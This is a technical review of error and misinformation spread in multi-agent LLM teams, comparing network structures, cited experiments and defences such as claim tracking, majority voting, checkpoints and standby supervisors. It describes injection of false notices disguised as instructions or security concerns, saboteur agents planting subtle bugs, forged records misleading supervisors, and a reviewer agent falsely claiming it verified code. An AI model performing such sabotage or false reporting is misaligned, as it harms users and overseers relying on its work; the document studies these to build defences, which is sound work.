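| Hierarchy (two-way star) | 2.45 | 0.041 |
| Peer-to-peer group with every pair linked | 6 | 0.017 |
| Blackboard that every agent reads in full and writes to | 6 | 0.017 |
| One-way pipeline | 0 | None |

The blackboard gets the same score as the peer-to-peer group because each agent reads what the other six have posted.

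The criterion comes from epidemiology. In *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) showed that for a wide range of disease models, the network affects the epidemic threshold only through this eigenvalue. Their theorem covers undirected networks, in which any two people in contact can infect each other. This restriction matters because links between agents often run one way.

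### The pipeline that scores zero

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ by giving one of five agents a random codeword and recording which agents' outputs contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each structure. The table also lists βρ(A) for five agents, where ρ(A) is 2 for the star and 4 for the complete graph.

| Five agents | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
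| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Complete graph | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 0.98 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.92 |

Coverage reached 0.92 in the chain, even though the error should die out under the criterion, because the run lasted only five rounds and the error fades slowly. With δ at 0.005, the chain's long-run growth factor is 0.995 per round, so the error would take about 138 rounds to halve.

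The criterion tests whether an error can sustain itself. That requires a loop, so that an agent can pass on a claim, drop it and later pick it up again from another agent that got it from the first. A structure without loops has a spectral radius of zero however many links it has, even the 21 links among seven stages that each read all the earlier ones. But an error can still cause a wrong decision in a pipeline by reaching the last stage once.

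*Topological resilience in non-normal networked systems* (2017) gives the one-way path as the simplest network in which a disturbance can grow for a while even though the eigenvalues indicate that it will die out.

For a single pass, it makes more sense to trace the error along each route. If seven stages run once each and every handoff passes on a false claim with probability β = 0.92, a false claim from the first stage reaches the seventh with probability 0.92⁶, or about 61%. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) generalized this calculation in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They measure how strongly each agent's output changes when an error enters its input, multiply these responses along every path in the run, and add up the results. Each call to an agent counts as a separate step, so a discussion with several rounds becomes a finite set of paths, and the method needs no assumption about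 the long run. On three language models, its predictions of how much an error would change the final output had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured changes (1 would be a perfect ranking).

### One false notice in six frameworks

The codeword had no meaning, so that experiment measured copying rather than belief. For a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues used a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They tested teams of three or four agents in six software frameworks, putting the notice in the instructions of each team's first or central agent.

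| Framework | Structure | Agents that finally adopted the notice |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% |

In the chains, the notice advanced one stage at a time. In the stars, the share of agents with the notice jumped once the central agent had adopted it, and in the meshes nearly every agent had it within three steps. The teams' reviewers didn't reliably stop it. Both chains let later stages see earlier work but had no loops, so both had a spectral radius of zero.

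This test was demanding because agents normally trust their instructions, and a reviewer can't easily tell that a notice is out of date unless it can look up the data source. The result shows that teams pass on a credible claim that no agent has reason to doubt, not that they pass on every kind of error.

Xie and colleagues acted as an outside attacker and inserted a false claim through ordinary messages. In most settings, the plain claim failed almost every time. When they presented it as a legitimate instruction or a security concern, it corrupted the final result in 77–100% of runs in five of the frameworks and in 32–52% of runs in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both connect their agents in a star, but the same attacks succeeded in at least 98% of LangGraph runs, so the shape of the graph alone does not explain the difference.

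Agents can adopt a false claim without always getting the answer wrong, either. Yu and colleagues planted factual errors in six kinds of multi-agent workflow that answered questions from Wikipedia articles. An error in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16–27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with only about 2–4 points for an error in one agent's input. For the release team, a false line in the shared test log would therefore be much more dangerous than the same line in one reviewer's notes.

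### Where the error starts

Xie and colleagues also tested how far a false claim spread from the hub and from a worker in the star frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. A claim planted at the hub reached every agent in both frameworks, while one planted at a worker had an infection rate of 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

The worker figures are oddly low. One agent is 25% of a team of four, so if the figures are shares of agents, even the chosen worker can't have adopted the claim in every run. The supervisor may not have called on that worker in some runs. If so, the figures partly reflect how the supervisor assigns work, as well as how well it filters reports.

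The direction of the result is still plausible, and other evidence supports it. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports that in networks of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, hallucinations from central agents spread faster and further, while those from agents at the edge often stayed contained.

The contagion model correctly predicts that an error at the hub is more dangerous than one at a worker, but it greatly underestimates the gap. In its equations for a star of four agents, an error at the hub initially grows about 1.7 times as fast as an error at a worker, and with δ near zero, both should eventually reach every agent. The model probably underestimates the gap because it uses the same β for every link. Workers are supposed to follow a supervisor's instructions, while a supervisor can ignore a worker's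 report or compare it with the others, so β is probably much higher from supervisor to worker than from worker to supervisor.

### More links, more exposure?

According to the criterion, a densely linked team is more vulnerable because each new link adds another chance of infection. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that this holds if every link carries the same influence. If each sender instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers, each added link weakens the sender's other links, and the threshold no longer depends on density.

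The fitted values suggest that real teams fall between two cases, one where an agent has a fixed budget of influence split among its readers and one where its influence per link is fixed. An agent in the five-agent chain has one reader and a β of 0.92. An agent in the complete graph has four readers, so β would be 0.23 with a fixed budget and 0.92 with fixed influence per link. The fitted value is 0.37. This also weakens the idea that β measures how gullible the agents are while A captures the structure, because β changes with the structure.

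Niu and colleagues tested the effect of extra links with six agents running on the model grok-4.3. The average number of neighbours that accepted a planted false claim in the first step rose from 0.67 in a ring to 1.67 in a complete graph, but the share of exposed neighbours that accepted it was one third in both. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own information and for its neighbour's claim, and always followed the higher score. The researchers had set the scores so that two of the six agents would accept the claim. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents, but it provides little evidence of how easily agents are misled without reliability scores.

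Removing links also makes it harder for agents to correct one another. Niu and colleagues calculate that if 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, independently, and take a majority vote with their neighbours, each needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. The number of links a team needs for accuracy may already be enough for errors to grow, in which case no number of links is safe.

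The model of Xie and colleagues leaves out this benefit. In their equations, an agent drops a false claim at the constant rate δ, however many other agents believe it. Six reviewers with the right answer therefore don't make the seventh any more likely to drop a wrong one. An agent that has examined and rejected the claim is also no harder to convince next time, whereas Niu and colleagues include a "corrected" state for such agents.

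Experiments on debates give more reason to doubt that β is constant. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave one of three honest agents a misleading passage. The others switched to its answer more often than to an uninformed agent's, but mainly because it disagreed with them more often. When it disagreed, it was no more persuasive than an uninformed agent that did the same. Speaking order also affected how often the others adopted its answer.

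The equations also predict only averages across runs. A coverage of 50% could mean that half the agents are wrong in every run or that all of them are wrong in half the runs, and the difference matters a lot for a release decision. Chance has a large effect in small groups. In simulations of 32 agents by Niu and colleagues, a claim with a growth factor of 1.2, which is above the growth threshold, reached seven or more agents in only about 20% of runs.

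The average also depends on the assumption that each attempt to convince an agent succeeds or fails independently. If failures were correlated, the claim would more often convince nearly all the agents or almost none. The model follows a single claim through a fixed graph, while a real supervisor may choose different workers in each round and real errors can combine. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

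### The cost of late correction

An early error becomes harder to remove as more work depends on it, an effect Xie and colleagues call *consensus inertia*. If the first agent reports that the update changes only documentation, the second may plan a short review, the third may leave out the file tests, and the fourth may report that all planned tests passed. Correcting the error then means redoing the plan and the tests as well as fixing the original report.

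The researchers corrected a false claim at different steps and counted the "polluted rounds" that had built up by then. The average was 1.0 for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This increase follows almost by definition, because a later correction leaves more time for polluted work to accumulate. The figures measure how much work a team would have to recheck, but they don't show that agents resist late corrections more than early ones.

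### Tracking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues' defence leaves the structure of the team alone and checks the messages on their way from one agent to the next. A program splits each message into single claims and compares them with a *lineage graph*, a record of the provenance of every claim and of which ones the system has confirmed. It then sorts the claims into three groups:

1. **Green:** the claim follows from confirmed ones, so it goes through.
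2. **Red:** the claim contradicts a confirmed one. The program returns the message to its sender with the evidence and asks for a new version. If the claim is still there after a set number of attempts, the program removes it.
3. **Yellow:** the record does not settle the claim. The cheapest mode passes it on with a warning label. A middle mode checks it against outside evidence if it comes from an influential agent, such as a supervisor, and the strictest mode checks every such claim.

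They tested the defence on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph.

| Defence | Runs without a corrupted final result | Runs with a usable, uncorrupted result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim tracking, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, middle mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim tracking, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
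| AGrail, which screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

AGrail, an existing safety filter, blocked many corrupted results but usually also left the team without a usable answer. In Gärtner's terms, it preserved safety but sacrificed liveness. Claim tracking, by contrast, can remove one sentence and let the rest of the message through.

Detection alone seems to help very little if later agents are free to ignore the warnings. When Xie and colleagues let the program label claims but not block or return them, only 3.1% of runs ended without corruption, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

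The headline figure of at least 89% of runs in which the defence prevents final infection is an average for its least resource-intensive mode. A third of those runs used the plain version of the attack, which often fails even without the defence. Excluding them lowers the average to about 86%. The rate is lowest, at 58%, on LangGraph when the claim is presented as a routine instruction.

The defence also exposes another weakness of the spectral criterion, which can predict growth even when an error spreads too slowly to matter before the run ends. In LangGraph, the cheapest mode lowered the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07 and final coverage from 80% to 18%. The criterion still predicted growth because the fitted δ was zero, which left βρ(A) greater than δ. For a team that works for a limited number of rounds, the speed of spread is more useful to know than whether the error would eventually take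 over.

Claim tracking is only as reliable as the evidence used to check the claims. The program checked uncertain claims with a knowledge base that the researchers had built and with GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model. A release team would need an equally reliable source on what its update does, but the agents' own tests are often the only source available. Every message also passes through the program, so an attacker who controlled it could reach all seven agents, as a corrupted supervisor could. Xie and colleagues did not test attackers who tamper with tools or adapt to the defence.

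## What happens in a pipeline when one stage fails or lies?

In a pipeline, each stage depends on all the stages before it. If the third of seven reviewers crashes, the fourth has nothing to work on and the team never reaches a release decision. If the third reviewer makes a mistake instead, the fourth builds on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives an example from a chain of agents that analyse company accounts. The first agent puts Boeing's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the third writes about rising costs, and the fourth approves the text.

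A delayed stage holds up every stage after it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* reports that, in tests with its tool, delaying one message by one second added 1.3 seconds to a two-agent pipeline but an average of 59 seconds to ChatDev. The median increase for ChatDev was 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs produced most of that average, and some of the difference is probably ordinary variation between runs.

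### Seven stages, each right 95% of the time

Suppose each of the seven stages is right 95% of the time when its input is right. If errors are independent and no stage repairs another's mistakes, all seven are right with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula 1 − (1 − V)^d for the probability that a chain of d agents fails when each agent fails with probability V. This is the probability that at least one agent makes a mistake, so the chain's real failure rate can be lower if later agents repair mistakes.

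One remedy is to have three agents do each stage's job and a voter pass on the answer that at least two of them give. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time, the stage fails only when two or three are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Seven such stages all give the right answer about 95% of the time, but the team now needs 21 agents.

This calculation assumes that the agents make independent errors, which is unlikely if all three run on the same model and read the same test log. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a model in which some fraction of the errors has a shared cause that makes all three agents wrong at once. Their formula gives these results for the release pipeline:

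| Agents per stage | Share of each agent's errors with a shared cause | One stage right | All seven stages right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 95.0% | 70% |
| 3 | 0% | 99.3% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 98.5% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 97.3% | 83% |
| 3 | 100% | 95.0% | 70% |

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) makes a similar estimate for three AI judges that are each wrong 15% of the time. With an assumed correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the majority would be wrong 11.4% of the time, compared with 6.1% if the errors were independent.

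Using different models should reduce shared errors, but even three unrelated models can't outvote a mistake in a report that the previous stage gave to all of them. Voters can also fail, and if each stage's voter fails 5% of the time, the tripled pipeline is right only 66% of the time, which is worse than the original seven agents.

Tunctürk and colleagues tripled the stage of a real pipeline in which an agent reads a chemical's hazard codes from a web page. Three different models read the same pages, and a program kept each code that a majority reported. On substances with several codes, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one made 7 in 69 and the weakest made 30 in 70. The majority vote was wrong once in 70 runs. It made up for the weaker models but didn't beat the best one. Voting would still help a designer who doesn't know in advance which model is best. The test covered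 only nine substances, so most of the runs repeated the same few cases.

Voting can work very well when each step is small and has one right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Their version had 20 disks and took more than a million moves. For each move, new agents voted until one answer was three votes ahead, and the system made no mistakes. By their formula, the same rule would raise the seven-stage pipeline's success rate to 99.9%, again assuming independent errors.

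Even in this simple task, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding very long or badly formatted answers made this less common. The agents also had the full strategy and the exact position of the disks, and a program could check whether two answers matched. Prose reviews of a software update are much harder to compare.

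### Early, middle and late stages

An early mistake affects all the work that follows. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, followed answers to multiple-choice questions through a chain of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic). Barrak attributed most of the unrepaired errors to the planner, and the later agents' repair rates were only 1.3% to 10.0%, depending on the model and role. This doesn't show that the planner misled the others, because all three agents saw the question and Barrak's rule assigns the error to the planner whenever all three are wrong. A question too hard for every model is therefore recorded as the planner's error.

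In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults at different points in more than 100 workflows, not all of them chains. Faults in the last stage did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later stages could often correct them. No later stage can correct the last one, so a malicious seventh reviewer can approve the update even if the other six have all reported that it deletes files.

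### What a checker needs to see

A checker at the end of the chain that sees only the previous stage's account can find contradictions but not a consistent falsehood. Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures in the first agent's output and let their four-agent chain continue. GPT-4o, without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of the false figures right after the first stage but only 50.9% in the final text. The detection rate of a program that compared numbers with reference data fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. Once an agent has turned a figure into a percentage or a sentence, a checker has less to compare. Some of the decline may be harmless, since later agents sometimes leave a figure out.

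In another experiment, Singh and Pawar ran a checking program after every handoff, and 16.2% of the false figures remained in the final report, compared with 60.7% without checks. When the same program ran at the end of the chain, 58.4% remained. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the comparison is unfair to the end check, because it could only flag errors, while the checks at the handoffs could pass corrections to the next agent. The result for the first handoff is more convincing, because the check there caught 75.4% of the false figures and all three checks together caught only 76.9%.

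Ro and colleagues would check the last stage first, while Singh and Pawar would start with the first handoff. Unlike Ro and colleagues, Singh and Pawar planted errors only at the start. A team that expects faults at any stage needs both checks.

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, tested a chain of three agents that judged in turn whether Taiwanese officials should be recalled from office. All three had the original evidence, but only the first also saw ten slanted social-media comments. The comments moved the first agent's verdict by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to 1, but moved the third agent's by only 0.078. The later agents partly returned to their own reading of the evidence.

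Much of the remaining bias reached later agents through the written reasons. When agents passed on only their numerical verdict and confidence, the later agents' average drift fell from 0.097 to 0.021. Only 4.9% of the first agent's reasons repeated a claim from the comments, so a checker that read only the messages would have found little to flag. The seventh reviewer should therefore read the code and the test log itself, preferably before it reads the other six reviews.

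### Better saboteurs and better repairers

Huang and colleagues found chains especially vulnerable to a faulty agent, but their chains had no stage that could correct that agent's work. McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, tested how much difference such a stage makes. Their chain had a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality reviewer. It worked on 164 short Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark. In the malicious runs, the engineer was told to insert subtle bugs and misleading comments.

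In one version of the chain, the reviewer wrote a report that no agent used, so the engineer's code was final. In the other, a sixth agent, the fixer, rewrote the code if the reviewer reported a problem. All agents in a run used the same model, from either the Qwen 3.5 or the Gemma 3 family. The table shows the share of problems solved, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Model | Honest engineer, no fixer | Malicious engineer, no fixer | Malicious engineer, with fixer |
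|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 84.1% | 56.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 84.1% | 60.4% | 81.1% |

Stronger models were generally better at both sabotage and repair, and repair nearly cancelled out the sabotage. The largest Qwen model's sabotage lowered performance by 53.7 percentage points without a fixer and 0.6 with one. Gemma was an exception, doing slightly more damage at 12B than at 27B. The damage also depended on the prompt. With MetaGPT's original role descriptions, the largest Qwen model's sabotage lowered performance by 39 points instead of 53.7.

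The conditions favoured the repairers. Every agent received the original problem and all earlier outputs, so the reviewer and fixer could compare the code with what it was supposed to do. With the larger models, the fixer could probably have solved most of the problems from scratch. The engineer followed fixed instructions and didn't adapt to the reviewer. McAllister and colleagues also never corrupted the fixer, which made the final changes to the code. They leave open whether repair keeps up with sabotage in models above 27B parameters, which include today's leading ones, or in large codebases where bugs are harder to spot.

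Among the models of 9B and above, the sabotage survived the review and fix stages on 19 problems. In seven cases the reviewer approved the bad code. One reviewer claimed to have worked through an example and got the right output, though the code gives a wrong one. Running the code on that example would have exposed the false claim, but the reviewers only reasoned about the code. In 11 cases the reviewer reported a problem but the fixer's version still failed. In the last case the reviewer found the bug, but its report also contained the phrase that meant "no issues". A simple text search matched that phrase, so the pipeline treated the report as an approval and skipped the fixer.

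### Equivocation and tracing

Each stage in a simple pipeline has only one reader, so equivocation (sending different reports to different readers) is hardly a threat, though a malicious stage can still mislead that reader with a single lie. Running three agents at each stage makes equivocation possible again, since a bad agent can send different reports to the three agents at the next stage. If each of those agents reads all three reports it receives and takes the majority, the two honest reports still form that majority, provided they match.

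The fixed order also makes faults easier to trace. Barrak looks for the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired. If the release team has saved all seven outputs, and the error persisted once it appeared, a developer can find that stage in at most three checks by starting in the middle and halving the search each time. In a group discussion, by contrast, agents can pick up a false claim from one another in any order.

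Barrak knew the right answers, but a release team may learn them only after the update has done damage. The saved outputs also need to show where their information came from, and Yang and colleagues warn that this record can get lost when agents summarise or translate messages. Even with complete records, people may not look back far enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined failed runs of several multi-agent systems, not all of them pipelines. In 37 of 88 runs, they traced the error to an earlier step than the one human annotators had marked as decisive, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

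### Checkpoints, retries and contracts

Developers can add several simpler safeguards between stages, and each misses certain faults.

| Safeguard | Faults it handles | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint: save each stage's output | A crash late in the chain | A wrong output that the system saved as if it were right |
| Retry: run a failed stage again | Temporary outages, lost messages, occasional random errors | Errors the model makes every time, malicious stages |
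| Typed contract: require certain fields and types of value | Missing fields, invalid values | False values in the right format |
| Rule contract: also enforce limits and consistency | Violations of a written rule | False statements that no rule covers |

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a pipeline that saves the output of each phase. If a step fails, the system returns to the last successful state and tries again with different agents or hints. If that fails too, it goes back to planning with a record of what went wrong. A limit on retries prevents endless loops.

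Going back to planning matters because the saved state often contains the mistake. Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude assess 95 failed runs from their records, without rerunning the systems. Claude judged that restoring an agent's state would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated it. It also judged that the systems responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying, but never fully removed the error. The sample contained only failures, so it excluded successful recoveries.

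Retries can do harm if a stage acts on the outside world. If the last agent publishes the update but the confirmation gets lost, a retry may publish it again. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may word its request differently the second time, so a key computed from the text may not match. Assigning the key before the agent writes the request avoids this problem.

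Typed contracts constrain the form of a message. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, for example, makes a model's response follow a given schema, with no required field missing and no value outside a permitted list. A report that all tests passed satisfies the schema even if the agent tested last week's version. A stricter contract could require the tested version's identifier to match the update's, but a lying agent could copy the right identifier.

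Barrak reports that structured handoffs raised accuracy by up to 36 percentage points in a chain of three Claude agents answering Python questions. Most of this gain probably didn't come from the handoffs, because Claude was already right about 96% of the time as the planner, before any handoff, compared with 54% when it answered the same questions alone. The prompt or the answer format seems a likelier explanation.

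Strict rules can also stop sound work. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested a commercial tool that checks each handoff against written rules, such as a maximum discount. In six simulated workflows, it halted 94 runs, and 35 of these halts were false alarms. If those runs count as failed work, teams with the tool scored lower than teams without it in four of the six workflows. The false alarms came from defects in the checker. The developers have since fixed these defects but have not retested the checker in live runs.

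## What happens in a hierarchy when a worker or the supervisor goes wrong?

In a simple hierarchy, the workers don't build on one another's output. If the agent that runs the tests crashes, the agent that scans for security holes can still finish, and a false test report won't necessarily mislead the other five workers. But every report goes to the supervisor, and no agent checks what the supervisor does with it. A faulty supervisor therefore matters much more than a faulty worker, as Xie and colleagues' infection rates also suggest.

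### A worker that stops

A supervisor can deal with a crashed worker by setting a deadline and giving the job to another worker if the first one misses it. A short deadline cuts off workers that are only slow, while a long one delays the release. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a system that checks directly whether agents are still running. At regular intervals, each agent sends another a short message that requires a reply. If no reply comes, it asks several other agents to try, and it declares the agent dead only if they fail too. If messages are delivered reliably, detecting a crash takes e/(e − 1), or about 1.6, intervals on average. The supervisor then gives the unfinished job to a replacement and keeps the results it already has.

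Laws and Nita-Rotaru compared their system with three others on questions that need facts from two Wikipedia pages, and made at least one agent crash during each task. The test was harsh, because each step had a 50% chance of a crash. The hierarchical version of their system produced an answer every time, and the other three systems never did. Of those three, Magentic-One, a hierarchy, failed after about 8 seconds. Internet of Agents, a hierarchy with several levels, took at least 100 seconds to fail because it detects a crash only when a job times out.

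A supervisor can also give the same job to several workers at once and accept the first answer. With three workers, this survives two crashes without delay. But it is a bad defence against lies, because a malicious worker that skips the work can easily answer first.

### A worker that is wrong

Deadlines don't help against a worker that sends a false report on time. To reject the report, the supervisor needs either a second answer to compare it with or a test that doesn't depend on the worker.

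In another experiment, Laws and Nita-Rotaru made one agent always return an irrelevant search result. When all ten of Magentic-One's workers could search the whole of Wikipedia, the team got 45.0% of the answers exactly right, about the same as the 42.5% without a faulty agent. When each worker could search only half of Wikipedia, the faulty agent cut the score from 25.5% to 6.5%. The comparison is rough because the fault-free runs handled several questions at once, but the faulty agent clearly did less harm when other workers had access to the same facts.

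The release team has this problem if its six workers do six different jobs, because the supervisor then has nothing to compare. It could assign several workers to each job, but it would cover fewer jobs:

| Workers per job | Jobs covered | What the supervisor can do about one false report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Nothing, unless it has a separate test |
| 2 | 3 | See that two reports disagree, but not which is false |
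| 3 | 2 | Outvote the false report, if the other two are right |

Asking the same worker to try again is a poor way to correct its error. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in a series of arithmetic steps that Anthropic's Claude carried out. Claude always recovered from a broken tool by doing the sum itself, but it never recovered from three less visible kinds of fault, such as a false value in its context. Retries reproduced the error. This was almost inevitable because the fault was still there on each retry, but the same would happen to a worker that reads the wrong test log twice.

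A separate test can replace the second answer. In simulations for *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, retries raised task success from 70.1% to 94.5% for easily detected faults such as timeouts. When tools returned plausible but wrong outputs, 13.2–17.6% of the completed outputs from systems without a verifier contained an undetected error. Adding a verifier reduced this to zero, though only for the kinds of error in the simulation. In the release example, the supervisor could have an ordinary program run the tests on the exact version under review and compare the result with the worker's report.

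### When the supervisor doesn't check

Supervisors often don't use the checks they have. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined 147 traces of ordinary agent runs. In 78 of them (53.1%), the agent in charge accepted a single uncorroborated result. In 56 traces, the agent stopped before it had carried out its plan.

The 53.1% is only a loose measure of how much supervisors trust workers, partly because about a fifth of the traces come from an agent that had no workers. In the example Bappy and colleagues give, the agent in charge failed to consult a worker rather than trusting one too much. It planned four searches, ran none of them and answered from memory.

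A supervisor may follow bad advice even when another subagent contradicts it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of supervisor model and agent software, giving each supervisor four subagents, one of which had a risky goal. When another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the supervisor still followed that advice in 72.0% of cases on average. Such contradictions arose in only 760 of 27,826 valid runs. But when supervisors had to consult all four subagents, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks and decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

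The supervisors were also influenced by labels that could show whether a subagent belonged to their own model family. When Mao and colleagues swapped these labels, supervisors obtained the risky response nearly three times as often. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three defences they tried, so the release supervisor should probably not be told which model wrote each of the six reports.

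### Strong supervisors with weaker readers

Developers often use an expensive model as the supervisor and cheaper ones as workers. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested how this affects reliability in two widely used coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They wrote 180 fictional facts, stored them in files and added forged records that contradicted them. A careful reader could spot a forgery because it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

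The supervisors were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and the weaker workers were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-terra. The table shows how many of the 180 facts each arrangement got wrong because of the forgery.

| Product and forgery | Supervisor reads the files | Weaker model reads them alone | Supervisor delegates to the weaker model | Supervisor delegates to an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
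| Claude Code, one forged note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, one forged note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |

Delegation alone did no harm, since supervisors made almost no errors when their workers were as strong as they were. With a weaker worker, the error rate rose most of the way to the worker's own. But the paper's title is too strong as a general rule. With five forged documents, the team made little more than half as many errors as the weak model alone. The team also failed on different facts, and got wrong only 5 of the 22 that the weak Claude model had got wrong in the first test. Nor is a strong supervisor always safe, since a different forgery fooled the Codex supervisor on 172 of the 180 facts when it read the files itself.

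Workers often left the warning signs out of their reports. With five forged documents, Claude Opus 5 noted the missing catalogue line in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, but the weaker worker mentioned it in only 96 of its 180 reports. The supervisor accepted the false claim in 21 of those 96 runs, and in 54 of the 84 runs where the worker left the warning out.

Wang and Mannby had removed the Claude Code supervisor's tools for reading files and instructed the Codex supervisor to delegate. In a smaller test of defences, the supervisor made 15 errors in 40 runs without any defence. Requiring the worker to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and adding a verifier that was told only that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. When the supervisor was told to read the record itself, it made no errors in 40 runs. The attack also failed in a code repository, where a quick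 search could settle the question, so the release team's supervisor may also resist it if it is allowed to search.

In a separate simulation, five models each wrote a final answer from one worker's report. If the worker had been fooled, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 runs. When they also had the source, they made no errors in 780 runs. Like the last reviewer in a pipeline, the release supervisor should therefore read the test log directly, at least for any finding that could decide the outcome.

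Wang and Mannby gave models the same false text either as a subagent's result or as a message from a peer. The models accepted it in 102 of 120 runs (85%) when it came as a subagent's result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came from a peer. Supervisors may therefore treat a worker's report as a finding even when they would treat the same text from a peer as an opinion.

### A supervisor that crashes

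If the supervisor crashes, the team loses its plan, the record of which worker is doing which job, and the only agent that can combine the results. The six workers may finish their current jobs, but no agent can take their reports or give them new work.

The usual remedy is a standby supervisor with a copy of the saved state. In the design by Laws and Nita-Rotaru, the supervisor regularly sends another agent the plan, the list of finished jobs, their outputs and the list of jobs in progress. That agent also watches the supervisor and starts a replacement from the latest copy if the supervisor stops responding. If four of the six release reports had arrived when that copy was made, the replacement would need to collect only the other two.

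If a team mistakes a slow supervisor for a failed one and replaces it, the team can end up with two supervisors. The old supervisor might tell a worker to publish the update while the new one tells it to wait. Laws and Nita-Rotaru solve a similar problem in their pipelines by numbering each restart, so that agents ignore messages with an older number. A hierarchy could number its supervisors in the same way.

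None of this protects the team from a supervisor that lies. It keeps responding, so the standby never takes over. It also writes the saved state, so any replacement would start from its false entries. PBFT can replace a bad leader because the backups receive each request and vote on it, whereas workers in a hierarchy usually receive only their own assignments.

The release team could get part of this protection by having each worker sign its report and send it to both the supervisor and the standby. The standby could then reach its own verdict and hold the release if the supervisor's verdict differed, which would catch a supervisor that had left out or altered a report. But an outsider couldn't tell which verdict was right without reading the reports, and a malicious standby could block every release.

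### A supervisor that lies or is deceived

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) divides a supervisor's work into five decisions, including who gets each job, how to combine the results and when to stop. A malicious supervisor can misuse any of them. It could give the security scan to the least capable worker, leave the report about deleted files out of its summary, or approve the update before the tests finish. The team could then release a harmful update even if all six workers did their jobs correctly.

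*MAGIQ* (2026), which proposes a security system for agents, makes the same assumption in its formal model. An attacker who controls the supervisor can replace both the task and the result, and the model then does not guarantee that the task is done correctly.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Train Locally, Learn Together*, tested a hierarchy of three analysts and a synthesizer, which wrote the final answer. They replaced one agent at a time with a model that lacked safety training and sent the team harmful requests. Replacing the synthesizer made the team most likely to comply. This is unsurprising, since no other agent could correct the synthesizer's answer.

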